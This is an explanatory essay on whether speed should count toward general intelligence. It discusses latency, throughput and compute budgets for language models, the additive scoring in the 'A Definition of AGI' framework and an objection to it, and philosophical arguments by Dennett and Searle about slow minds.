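# Should speed count toward general intelligence? Response time, compute budgets and scoring

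## What speed, latency and compute mean for a system that answers questions

An intelligence test for people or machines can score only correctness, or it can also penalize slow answers. The choice has a limited effect among people, because no adult who can solve a problem takes a million times longer than another adult who can. Software's running time can vary that much, because a program gives the same output on an extremely slow computer as on a fast one, as long as the slow one keeps running.

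Suppose two systems receive the same questions and give the same correct answers, but one takes a minute per answer and the other takes a thousand years. Some people find it obvious that the two are equally intelligent, since their answers match. Others find it just as obvious that a system that needs a thousand years to answer a question is not intelligent in any sense worth measuring. No existing AI system is remotely as slow as the second one, but anyone who designs a test of AI still has to take a position on whether speed counts, even if they don't notice doing so.

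"Slow" can refer to a long wait, a low rate of output, a long chain of steps, a large amount of calculation or, more loosely, a large bill. A system can do badly on one of these and well on another.

### Latency and throughput

*Latency* is the time from receiving a question to delivering the finished answer. *Throughput* is the number of answers completed per unit of time. Engineers who run large language models use nearly the same definitions. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) defines latency as the average time from a user's request to the final response, and also recommends tracking the slowest one or five percent of requests. It measures throughput in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, rather than answers.

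Response time should be measured to the finished answer. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) splits the full wait into the delay before the machine starts on the request, the time to process the prompt and the time to produce the output. Companies often advertise the time to the *first* token, which leaves out nearly all of the output time. A system could produce its first word within a second and still take a thousand years to finish its answer.

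Suppose system A works on 1,000 questions at once and takes an hour to answer each, while system B works on one question at a time and takes one second per question.

- A has a latency of 3,600 seconds and a throughput of 1,000 answers an hour.
- B has a latency of one second and a throughput of 3,600 answers an hour.

Given one question and a ten-second deadline, B answers with nine seconds to spare and A is almost an hour late. If A gets ten times the hardware, it can work on 10,000 questions at once, and its throughput rises to 10,000 answers an hour, nearly three times B's. Its latency is still an hour, so it still misses every ten-second deadline. Adding copies does not reduce latency. A trillion copies of the thousand-year system, with staggered starting times, would eventually deliver about 32 answers a second, but the first would arrive a thousand years after the first question.

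B's weakness is that questions have to queue. If 1,000 arrive together, B answers ten within ten seconds and the other 990 late, the last after almost 17 minutes, even though it works as fast as ever. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) reports the same effect in practice, with long waits for requests that the software processed quickly once it admitted them.

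Which quantity matters depends on the use. *Shift Parallelism* (2025), a paper on serving language models, treats waiting times as what determines quality for interactive applications and throughput as what determines it for bulk work. Throughput also affects the provider's costs. System A would be acceptable to somebody who wants a million documents translated by Friday, but not to somebody having a conversation with it.

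### Steps, computation and money

More hardware can't always shorten the wait for an answer. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) explains why with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle a solver can fill in many blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions in order. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as a single hard one, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

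Put some numbers on this. Let *W* be the total number of operations in a task and *D* the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. With *p* processors that each take a time τ per operation,

latency ≥ τ × max(*D*, *W*/*p*).

Solving 1,000 easy puzzles of 1,000 steps each takes a million steps in total, and so does solving one hard puzzle with a million steps that each depend on the one before. At a millisecond per step, a single processor needs about 17 minutes for either job. A thousand processors can finish the easy puzzles in one second by solving one each, but they still need about 17 minutes for the hard one.

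Liu and colleagues define the distinction using a standard class from complexity theory. A problem is parallel if it can be solved by a circuit whose width grows only polynomially with the size of the input and whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of that size. Otherwise it is inherently serial. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems with efficient algorithms are inherently serial, but nobody has proved that any are. The classification also concerns the worst case, so many instances of a serial problem may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

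Language models do both parallel and sequential work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model can read the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time. A model that reasons at length before it answers therefore adds sequential steps, and a faster chip would speed it up much more than a second rack of chips would. The thousand-year system's response time alone doesn't show which kind of work is making it slow. It might be running a task that could be split across many processors on a single weak one, in which case its owner could fix the problem by buying more. Or its method might need an enormous chain of sequential steps, in which case only a faster processor or a better method would help.

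Money is a separate quantity, because providers charge different prices for the same computation at different speeds. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest large model, as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists double those prices for faster output that also stays steadier at peak demand. Suenaga (2026), in *Try out OpenAI API Flex processing*, describes a batch service that charges half the regular price but can take up to 24 hours. A test designer who sets a *compute budget*, a limit on the computation, tokens, money or running time allowed for a task, therefore has to say which of these the budget limits.

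### One model, many latencies

To compare systems across tasks of different sizes it helps to divide by something. The *slowdown factor* is

*r* = (the system's time on a task) / (a reference time for the same task),

where the reference is usually the time that a competent human needs. If a competent person answers in a minute, the thousand-year system has an *r* of about 526 million. If the person needs a week, the same thousand years give an *r* of about 52,000. A value below 1 means that the system is faster than the person.

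Unlike a model's number of parameters, *r* depends on how the model is served. In August 2026 OpenAI put its model GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras and, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), ran it up to 14 times faster than its standard service. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* correctly describes this as a new way to serve an existing model. Every *r* already measured for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore fall by a factor of up to 14 without any change to the model. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes a similar service, which offers output up to 2.5 times faster from the same model at a premium price, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities".

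Load and distance also affect measured speed. Epoch AI suspects that much of the noise in its timings of commercial models comes from queueing and routing. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis times models under concurrent load from a single Google data-centre region. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* warns that this may favour some providers because of where their servers are. A value of *r* therefore describes a model on particular hardware, under a particular load and at a particular price.

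The user's settings also change it, and here the extra time does buy something. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra, has five "effort" levels that govern how much it reasons. These are the figures in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Effort | Wait for first token of the answer (seconds) | Minutes per index task | Output tokens over the whole index (millions) | Intelligence Index score |
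|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.07 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 43 |
| Medium | 5.91 | 6.6 | 18.2 | 52 |
| High | 36.70 | 8.0 | 25.6 | 55 |
| Extra high | 96.50 | 9.4 | 32.3 | 55 |
| Maximum | 200.35 | 19.2 | 54.3 | 57 |

From the lowest setting to the highest, the number of tokens grows about fivefold, the time per task sixfold and the wait for an answer to begin 65-fold. The waits come from a separate set of timing prompts, and the minutes per task are calculated from token counts and output speed, so the columns don't describe the same runs. The cost per task grows about fourfold, from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at maximum, on the version of the index in use that September (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

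### How people compare

The typical gap between speakers in a conversation is around 200 milliseconds, according to the review *Human turn-taking development*, which also cites an investigation of 24 languages with an average of only 59 milliseconds. People can't think of a reply that fast. In the figures collected in *Breathing for answering*, a person needs 600 to 1,200 milliseconds to begin naming a picture and about 1,500 to begin a simple sentence describing one, and even the fastest human reactions take 100 to 200. People probably plan their reply while the other person is still talking. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* cautions that naming pictures in a laboratory is not much like conversation, and that many of the short gaps come before fillers and murmurs of assent. Even so, timing a reply from the end of the question leaves out any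 planning done before then.

Simple reactions, such as pressing a button when a light appears, take about a quarter of a second. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, the healthy participants' median reaction time was 250 milliseconds for a visual signal and 209 for a sound.

Language models start later than that. In 2025 the essay *Ultra Instinct*, by a member of the humanoid-robot company 1X, put the time to first token at about half a second for a typical large model, and the delay of voice assistants at half a second to a second. Epoch AI's more recent measurements use much longer prompts. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.32 seconds to begin its output after a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds after one of about 850,000. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, took 2.34 and 15.14 seconds, so which of the two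 is faster depends on the length of the prompt.

GPT-6 Astra's wait gives an *r* of about 15 at low effort and about 1,000 at maximum, measured against a conversational gap of 200 milliseconds. The comparison is rough and puts the model at a disadvantage, because the timing prompts run to thousands of tokens, more than a person could read between turns of a conversation. On longer jobs the model can be faster than a person. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to do many time-consuming chores faster than its user could. If that is right, *r* is below 1 for those chores.

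### Three claims about speed

Test makers usually want one number at the end. A *composite ability score* is a single figure that combines results on several abilities or tests, most often as a weighted sum,

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where each *s* is one result and the weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights, a score of 80 in mathematics and 40 in reading makes 60, and so does 60 in both. The Intelligence Index in the table above is a composite. Its version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in fields such as coding, science and office work, and Artificial Analysis reports speed beside the index instead of inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose differently in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), where speed is one of the ten equally weighted abilities in their AGI score.

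Whether speed should count toward general intelligence depends on how the two are related, and people who say that speed "matters" may mean any of three things.

People who count speed toward intelligence may mean that speed is *evidence* of intelligence. There is some support for this in humans. *Two separate, large cohorts reveal potential modifiers of age-associated variation*, a study with 75,666 participants in its online cohort, used a simple reaction-time task partly because intelligence influences performance on it. But such evidence depends on a stable link between speed and ability, and a customer can make a language model faster without changing its ability by paying for a faster service. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) point out in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* that computer hardware and software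 add delays to measured human reaction times, and they built a calibrated test to correct for this. Calibration works there because everybody agrees that the monitor is not part of the person, whereas there is no settled view on whether the chip is part of the AI.

They may mean that intelligence must be fast to be *useful*. This is the easiest of the three to accept. The uses OpenAI suggests for its fastest service include diagnosing a system failure during the outage and answering a shopper who is still deciding. A correct diagnosis is of little use after the outage is over, but it is still correct. Someone can therefore agree that speed affects usefulness and still think that a system that gives the same answer later is just as intelligent.

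Or they may mean that speed is *part of what intelligence is*. *Ultra Instinct* comes close to this view. It describes a spectrum of decisions, from choosing a project at work to swerving a car, and predicts that any system unable to act well across a broad part of that spectrum "will seem 'incomplete'". That is a weaker claim than saying the system would be less intelligent, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice for a company that builds fast-reacting robots. But the essay also observes that plants look much more purposeful in a sped-up film, which suggests that people may fail to recognise intelligence that runs at an unfamiliar pace.

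Anthropic promises in its documentation that faster output leaves intelligence unchanged, which assumes that speed is not part of intelligence. One company's usage doesn't settle whether speed should count, but it shows that this narrower sense of "intelligence" is a natural one.

Questions without a deadline show the difference between saying that speed makes a system more useful and saying that it makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a conjecture is true, and she and her successors are willing to wait as long as it takes. Someone who thinks speed matters only for usefulness has no reason to rate a system that answers in a thousand years below one that gives the same answer in a minute. But if speed is part of intelligence, the slower system is still less intelligent, and anyone who holds this view has to say by how much.

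## How an additive score treats an extremely slow system

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives speed ten points out of a hundred. It counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results.

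The AGI score has ten equally weighted parts. Three cover learned knowledge and skills (general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing), three cover memory (working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval), and two cover perception (visual and auditory processing). The other two are on-the-spot reasoning and speed. Each part divides into smaller tests worth a few points, and the points add up to a total between 0 and 100%, where 100% means AGI. The paper gives two reasons for the equal weights. They favour breadth, and nobody knows which abilities deserve more weight, because reasoning tests predict a person's results on other tests but may not do so for an AI system.

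Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights are possible. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes a way to judge claims about AGI. It argues that although the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, whoever builds the score still chooses the weights and the rule for combining them, and ought to disclose those choices.

### The ten speed tests

Speed here means doing *simple* tasks quickly. On each of ten tests, a system earns one point if it does at least as well as the average well-educated adult and nothing if it is slower. Time it spends "thinking" about a simple task counts against it.

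| Speed test | Example from the paper | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual search | Find every "a" and "t" in a passage | 0 | 0 |
| Perceptual comparison | Find the mismatched names in two lists | 0 | 0 |
| Reading speed | Read for 60 seconds, then explain a word from the text | 1 | 1 |
| Writing speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| Number facility | Compute 9 × 10 × 11 | 1 | 1 |
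| Simple reaction time | Type a letter at every blue flash in a video | 0 | 0 |
| Choice reaction time | Answer L or R to match the direction of an arrow | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection time | Spot the one character that differs between two strings | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison speed | Pick the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointer fluency | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds | 0 | 0 |

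The total score more than doubled, from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) to 57% for its GPT-5 (2025), while the speed score stayed at 3 out of 10. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 was much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but slower at some tasks that involve sound, images or operating a computer. GPT-5 also sometimes reasoned at length about questions that didn't need it. (Khoja also co-wrote the definition.)

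These results already show how little the speed score records. GPT-4 couldn't do most of the tasks with sound and images at all, while GPT-5 could do some of them slowly, and both got zero. The tests are just as blind to speed above the human level. For reading speed the paper suggests timing how long a model takes to begin its output after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about five hours for that much text. GPT-6 Sol, in the timings given earlier, began its output within 18 seconds even after 850,000 tokens, so it would beat the person by a factor of at least a thousand, and would earn the same single point as a model that beat the person by a minute. (One oddity is that comparison speed earned both models nothing, although all the paper's examples for it are plain text.)

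Hendrycks and colleagues also present the definition on a website, which in August 2026 still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since then, so readers can learn little about current models from the published scores. The scores still show how the scoring rule works, and the objection below is about that rule.

### The objection

The paper reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, through *A definition of AGI* (2025), a thread that a user called pegasus started on 26 October. It drew more than 500 comments. One of them, by the user jagrsw in pegasus's thread, called the additive scoring "sus". The comment is only a few sentences long, but it contains a complete argument:

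1. The AGI score is a sum, and speed contributes at most 10 of its 100 points.
2. A system could be perfect on the other nine abilities and score zero on speed.
3. A speed score of zero is compatible with any delay, however long.
4. So a system could score 90 and still take any length of time to answer.
5. If the delay is long enough, the system is nowhere near AGI.
6. So a system that is nowhere near AGI could score 90, and the sum is a bad measure.

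To illustrate premise 5, jagrsw imagines a huge parallel search on Commodore 64s, home computers of the 1980s, that produces its answer after "BeaverNumber(100) years". The name refers to the busy beaver function, which is defined using Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules while it reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The busy beaver number for *n* is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* internal states and two symbols can take, starting from a blank tape, if it eventually stops. For two, three and four states the numbers are 6, 21 and 107. For five states the number is 47,176,870, which mathematicians proved in 2024. For six it is larger than a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below. The function eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate, and BeaverNumber(100) years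 is vastly longer than the age of the universe.

The argument works only because the system's response time is finite. A system that never finished would give no answers, so it would score zero on everything and pose no problem for an additive score.

The system in the example is crude as well as slow. Someone may agree with jagrsw because they wouldn't call a blind search on old home computers intelligent at any speed, not because it is slow. But the arithmetic in premises 1 to 4 would be the same for a brilliant mathematician who thought extremely slowly. The main point of dispute is premise 5, a claim about intelligence that arithmetic can't settle. Premise 2 is easier to check.

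### Is it really 90?

Other abilities in the framework also contain timed tests, so an extremely slow system cannot get a perfect score on the other nine. The largest timed part is retrieval fluency, which makes up six of the ten points for long-term memory retrieval. A typical task is to list as many uses for a pencil as possible in 60 seconds. The system has to do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult, but one that needs a thousand years to answer would list nothing in that time.

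The table works through the other candidates in the paper's appendices.

| Part of the score | Points | Why an extremely slow system loses them | Highest total still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | An adult is faster on every test | 90 |
| Retrieval fluency | 6 | Nothing finished within the time limit | 84 |
| Natural conversation | 1 | The test rules out long delays | 83 |
| Spatial scanning | 1 | The definition mentions speed, but the instructions set no limit | 82 |
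| Dual n-back | 1 | The system must respond while sounds and images keep coming | 81 |
| Rhythm | 1 | One task is to play or hum along with a beat | 80 |
| Current affairs | 1 | "Who is the current president?" may have a new answer by then | 79 |

The text clearly supports the deductions that bring the score down to 83. Any further deductions depend on how an evaluator reads the instructions. For instance, an evaluator could judge the answer to the question about the president by the day it was asked, or slow down the sounds and images in the n-back test, where the task is to notice when an item matches the one two places earlier. A fair estimate is therefore about 82, with a range from 79 to 83.

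The remaining tests have no stated time limit, including some that people normally take under one. A top mark in an Advanced Placement exam is enough for the science points, and American students sit those exams under a time limit, but the paper sets none for a machine. A task in the visual reasoning section comes from the Digit Symbol Substitution Test, which measures how many symbols a person can match in a minute or two, but here the system only has to match them correctly. The long-term memory tests define the waiting period as "48 hours' worth of experiences" instead of a length of clock time, so a slow system may take as long as it needs to go through them.

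An extremely slow system could meet the specific criterion for one fluency test, the Stroop task. In this task, a person names the ink colour of a printed word, and takes longer when the word names a different colour. A system passes if this extra delay is below 90 milliseconds. A system that took exactly a thousand years to answer, whether or not the word named a different colour, would have no extra delay. It would still miss the general time limit for fluency, so it probably shouldn't get the point.

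The score might also need correcting upward, because the paper lets evaluators measure speed by latency or throughput. As calculated earlier, a trillion staggered copies of the thousand-year system would eventually deliver about 32 answers a second, faster than any adult does sums. An evaluator who measured throughput could give the system a point for number facility. But most of the examples require an immediate response or have a deadline, so latency suits them better.

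So jagrsw's 90 is too high by about eight points. The correction does little to defend the AGI score, because 82 is still 25 points more than GPT-5 got, and GPT-5 answers within seconds or minutes. Like the 90, the 82 is also constant, since a system that is already too slow for every timed test can become a billion times slower without losing another point.

In practice, nobody could award the thousand-year system its 82 points, because an evaluator would die before it answered a question. If she counted unanswered questions as wrong, the system would score close to zero, as jagrsw would want. But that result depends on how long she is willing to wait, and the paper gives no rule for this. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to produce their own estimates of the score. One who gives up after an hour and another who waits for a month could report very different totals for the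 same system, and both would have followed the instructions.

### Two ways for addition to fail

The problem is more general than one paper's choice of tests. Let *A* be a system's combined score on everything except speed, and let *s*(*r*) be a speed score that falls as the slowdown factor *r* rises. Both lie between 0 and 1. If speed has weight *w*, the total is

*S* = (1 − *w*)*A* + *w* × *s*(*r*).

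The lowest possible speed score is 0, so *S* is never less than (1 − *w*)*A*. Slowness can therefore lower the total by at most *w*, whatever the shape of *s*. With *w* = 0.1 and *A* = 1, the total can't fall below 0.9. The timed tests in the other abilities make *w* effectively larger, about 0.18, which gives the 82.

Giving speed more weight lowers the score of an extremely slow system, but it raises the score of a fast system that is always wrong. If speed has weight *w*, a system that is always right but endlessly slow scores 1 − *w*, while one that answers instantly but is always wrong scores *w*. The two scores add up to 1, so at least one of these useless systems scores 0.5 or higher, whatever the weight.

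The AGI score avoids rewarding a system that answers instantly but wrongly, because most of its speed tests require a correct answer. An answer to 9 × 10 × 11, for example, earns the point only if it is both right and quick. This rule is stricter than addition, which lets one quality make up for the lack of the other, but the paper applies it only to simple tasks.

A designer could instead remove the cap and subtract a penalty that grows with the delay:

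*S* = *A* − *c* × *r*,

where *c* is a positive constant. Now slowness has no maximum cost, and this causes the opposite trouble. Accuracy can raise the total by at most 1, while the penalty can grow without limit. As soon as *r* is greater than 1/*c*, a system that gets everything right scores less than one that instantly gets everything wrong.

Choosing a smaller *c* doesn't solve this. The penalty is negligible, under a hundredth of a point, when *r* is below 0.01/*c*, and it more than cancels a perfect score when *r* is above 1/*c*, so any given *c* is useful only over a hundredfold range of slowdowns. To take half a point from a system with an *r* of a million, a designer would set *c* to 0.0000005. A system that takes a thousand times as long as a person would then lose only 0.0005 points, while the thousand-year system, with an *r* of 526 million for a one-minute question, would lose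 263.

A single slow answer can also decide the result. If a system answers 999 of 1,000 questions at human speed and takes a billion times as long on the last one, its average *r* is about a million. Under the capped rule, that answer would lower the score by at most a thousandth of the weight given to speed.

Three invented systems show both failures. Suppose a person needs one minute per question. A system that is at least that fast gets full marks for speed, and a slower one gets 1/*r*. The capped sum weights accuracy at 0.9 and speed at 0.1.

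| System | Accuracy | *r* | Time per question | Capped sum | Uncapped, *c* = 0.1 | Uncapped, *c* = 0.000001 | Uncapped, *c* = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.9 | 1 | 1 minute | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Slow expert | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 0.90 | −99,999 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Fast mediocre | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.6 seconds | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the capped sum, the slow expert scores almost as high as the human, although it takes nearly two years to answer each question. If the human's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.88, the slow expert would score higher. If the slow expert became another million times slower, taking 1.9 million years per question, its score would still be 0.90. In the uncapped columns, the slow expert ranks last or first depending on *c*, and nothing about the three systems determines which *c* is correct.

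The logarithm of *r* works better over the range in the table. With *S* = *A* − 0.1 × log₁₀(*r*), the human scores 0.90, the fast mediocre system 0.80 and the slow expert 0.40, which many people would find reasonable. But the logarithm has no limit at either end. The penalty for a busy-beaver delay is still enormous. A system that answers ten billion times as fast as a person gets a bonus of 1.0, so it ties with a perfect human-speed system even if all its answers are wrong.

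An unlimited penalty for slowness makes sense when every hour of delay costs the same amount, as when a factory stands idle until somebody finds the fault. A slow enough diagnosis then costs the owner more than it is worth. Even so, the owner can limit the loss by calling someone else. The hourly cost is also a fact about the factory, so it is strange to include it in a measure of the diagnostician's intelligence.

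### Why no choice of weights works

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) explains when it is legitimate to add the values of separate attributes. Suppose an outcome has two attributes, such as whether an answer is right and whether it arrives in time. Adding their values is legitimate only if a person's preferences among gambles depend on the chances of each attribute separately, and not on how the attributes are combined. Keeney and Raiffa call this condition *additive independence*.

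A coin toss is enough to test this. Consider two gambles for somebody who needs an answer before a deadline:

- Gamble 1: heads, the answer is right and on time. Tails, it is wrong and late.
- Gamble 2: heads, the answer is right and late. Tails, it is wrong and on time.

Both gambles offer a 50% chance of a right answer and a 50% chance of an answer on time, so any additive score must rate them equally. But gamble 1 has a 50% chance of an answer that is both right and on time, while gamble 2 has no chance of one, so anyone with a real deadline prefers gamble 1.

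Written as an equation, an additive value *v* must satisfy

*v*(right, on time) + *v*(wrong, late) = *v*(right, late) + *v*(wrong, on time).

With a strict deadline, an answer has value only if it is both right and on time. If that value is 1, the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 0. Changing the weights won't fix this, because the equation has to hold for every additive score. An additive score can't make the value of a correct answer depend on whether it arrives in time.

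Without a deadline, as with the mathematician whose successors are willing to wait, a right answer is worth 1 whenever it arrives. Both sides then equal 1 and addition works, but speed gets a weight of zero because being on time no longer adds anything. Addition also works for the idle factory, as long as the owner has to wait, because the delay costs the same whether the diagnosis turns out right or wrong.

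Fourati makes a related complaint in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which proposes a different kind of average. He argues that adding up the ten abilities implicitly assumes they are independent and can compensate for one another, so an excellent result in one can hide the total absence of another. A sum may still be a fair summary if the abilities are statistically related, meaning that systems good at one tend to be good at another. Keeney and Raiffa's condition instead requires that the worth of one ability not depend on the level of another. The worth of mathematical ability clearly does depend on speed if the answers would arrive thousands of years late.

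A good reply to all this is that the AGI score was never meant to measure worth. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring cognitive abilities and leave economic value to others. If so, a condition about preferences doesn't apply, and the case against the sum depends on premise 5, the claim that a system becomes less intelligent, not just less useful, as its delay grows. Someone who rejects premise 5 has no reason to worry about the slow expert's 0.90, but then it is hard to see why the expert should lose 0.10 for being slow.

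### What the paper says about its own total

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of the objection. In their framework, only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so a system that fails the speed tests by any margin isn't AGI. Jagrsw's machine would therefore not qualify.

It doesn't address the word "almost", which jagrsw used. Scores below 100% also matter, since the paper presents its 27 and 57 as measures of progress and of the gap that remains. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5, which scored 57, as "roughly halfway to AGI", and by that measure 82 is most of the way. In the same article, Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could score above 95% while failing four of the ten speed tests, no matter how slow it was on those four.

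A system could score 100% and still be extremely slow at hard problems, because the speed tests contain only simple tasks and the tests of mathematics and reasoning have no time limit. It could read, chat, react and do sums as fast as a person, but solve each competition algebra problem by an exhaustive search that takes a thousand years. It would still earn all ten points for speed and all ten for mathematics, lose no points elsewhere for its slowness, and count as a full AGI. This result is worse than the one jagrsw complained about, and closer to how current models behave, since they also answer easy questions quickly and spend far longer on hard ones.

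The paper also warns that the total "could be misleading". For example, a system could score 90% with nothing for long-term memory storage, and would suffer from a kind of amnesia. This is the same objection that jagrsw makes about speed. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, instead considers a system with 90% on speed and no memory storage, which would get nine points towards AGI for being quick. Reynolds would give speed a lower weight. That would reduce the forgetful system's credit for speed, but it would also raise the slow system's total, which is 1 − *w*.

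An additive score fits badly with the paper's own comparison of intelligence to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". If an engine has nine perfect parts and a seized crankshaft, an equally weighted sum would score it at 90%, even though it can't run.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. This is good advice, and it solves half of the problem, because a row of tens with a zero for speed clearly shows a weakness. But the profile consists of the same capped scores as the total. A system that takes 10% longer than an adult on every speed test gets a zero, and so does one that takes a thousand years, so readers can't distinguish them from the profile alone. To make the difference visible, an evaluator would have to publish the times themselves, or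 the slowdown factor *r* for each kind of task, including the hard ones.

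## Whether a very slow thinker can be intelligent

The objection to additive scores depends on the claim that taking longer to answer makes a system less intelligent, not just less useful. Philosophers were arguing about this long before anyone scored language models. Some hold that intelligence is the ability to deal with a world that keeps changing while the system thinks, so a system whose answers always come too late isn't intelligent. Others hold that intelligence lies in the quality of the thinking, which doesn't depend on its speed.

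### A world that does not wait

The argument that speed is essential goes like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find out what is going on and do something sensible about it.
2. Nearly everything that goes on has a deadline. The milk boils over, the bus leaves, the leopard arrives.
3. A slow enough system finds out about each of these things only after the deadline.
4. So a slow enough system can do nothing sensible about nearly everything that goes on, and it isn't intelligent.

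Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argues that speed matters to intelligence, using the example of *Flatland*, a Victorian novel about beings who live in two dimensions. A critic had objected that such beings couldn't have brains, because in a plane you can't wire each of five things to all the others without two wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could then have as many connections as a solid one, and would only be slower. But he thinks this loss matters a great deal, because if you can't work out what is changing around you fast enough to fend for yourself, you are "not practically intelligent", however complex you are.

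Dennett then imagines two machines that run the same program, but one is made of beer cans tied together with string and runs a million times slower. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. If the fast machine needs a fifth of a second to step out of the way of a bicycle, the slow one needs more than two days. For this reason alone, he says, we may call the fast machine literally a mind and deny that the slow one is.

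Some of what he says supports the other side. The word "practically" leaves room for a kind of intelligence that isn't practical. He also asks whether certain patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or have brains that are "just terribly slowed down but otherwise normal". The condition is crippling either way, as he says, but the question makes sense only if being slow and being demented are different things. And he says that if real computers proved too slow to act as intelligences in our world, AI researchers could still claim to have found the essence of mentality. It is hard to see how they could have found it in a program that lacks it when run slowly.

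### Speed and the Chinese room

Dennett wrote *Fast Thinking* as a reply to John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese room thought experiment. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, someone who knows only English sits alone in a room and follows English instructions for manipulating strings of Chinese characters. To people outside, someone in the room appears to understand Chinese. Searle argues that a computer is in the same position. A program only gives it rules for manipulating symbols by their form, which isn't enough to give the symbols meaning. Since minds have meaningful thoughts, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for having a mind.

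The Chinese room, if it could think at all, would think extremely slowly. Suppose the person inside runs a language model by hand, doing one calculation per second, and the model needs a trillion calculations for each token. The first token of the reply would take about 32,000 years, so the people outside would have little reason to suspect that anyone in the room understood Chinese.

Dennett accepts that a program on a shelf has no meaning. But he thinks the right program, running on a fast enough machine, could control a body that sees, talks, decides and investigates, and that it would lack no further kind of meaning. Searle credits the brain's biochemistry with a special power to produce minds. Dennett suggests that if biochemistry matters, it may be simply because it is fast. Nerve cells might use their own molecules to calculate, and an electronic copy of this activity might run too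 slowly to control a body in time. He admits that this is speculative, but in 1987 he was willing to bet that only an organic brain could control anything as clever in real time as C-3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*. Language models on silicon chips now hold conversations with delays of a few seconds, so he seems to have been wrong about the talking part.

None of this would persuade Searle. He told Dennett in a letter that control powers "by themselves are irrelevant", and thought that a robot could get along perfectly well in the world and still be a "total zombie". (Dennett later complained in the *New York Review of Books* that Searle had never replied to *Fast Thinking* and several other criticisms.) The person in the Chinese room doesn't seem to learn Chinese by working faster, either. Searle therefore agrees with the defenders of slow minds that speed is irrelevant, but he denies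 their claim that the right program is enough for a mind.

### The same thoughts, a million times later

Suppose scientists scan a person's brain and simulate it on a computer, neuron by neuron. Nobody can do this for a human brain yet, but philosophers often discuss the possibility, which is called *whole brain emulation*. Assume the emulation thinks just as the person did, but a million times more slowly. A thought that took one second now takes eleven and a half days, a one-minute puzzle takes almost two years, and a night's sleep takes about 900 years.

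The slowed emulation still has the same thoughts. Each state of a program, together with any input, determines the next, and the time between two states isn't part of either. So the slow emulation goes through the same states in the same order as the fast one, makes the same mistakes, notices them at the same point in the argument and reaches the same answer. If its thinking was intelligent at full speed, it is difficult to say what it lacks when slowed down.

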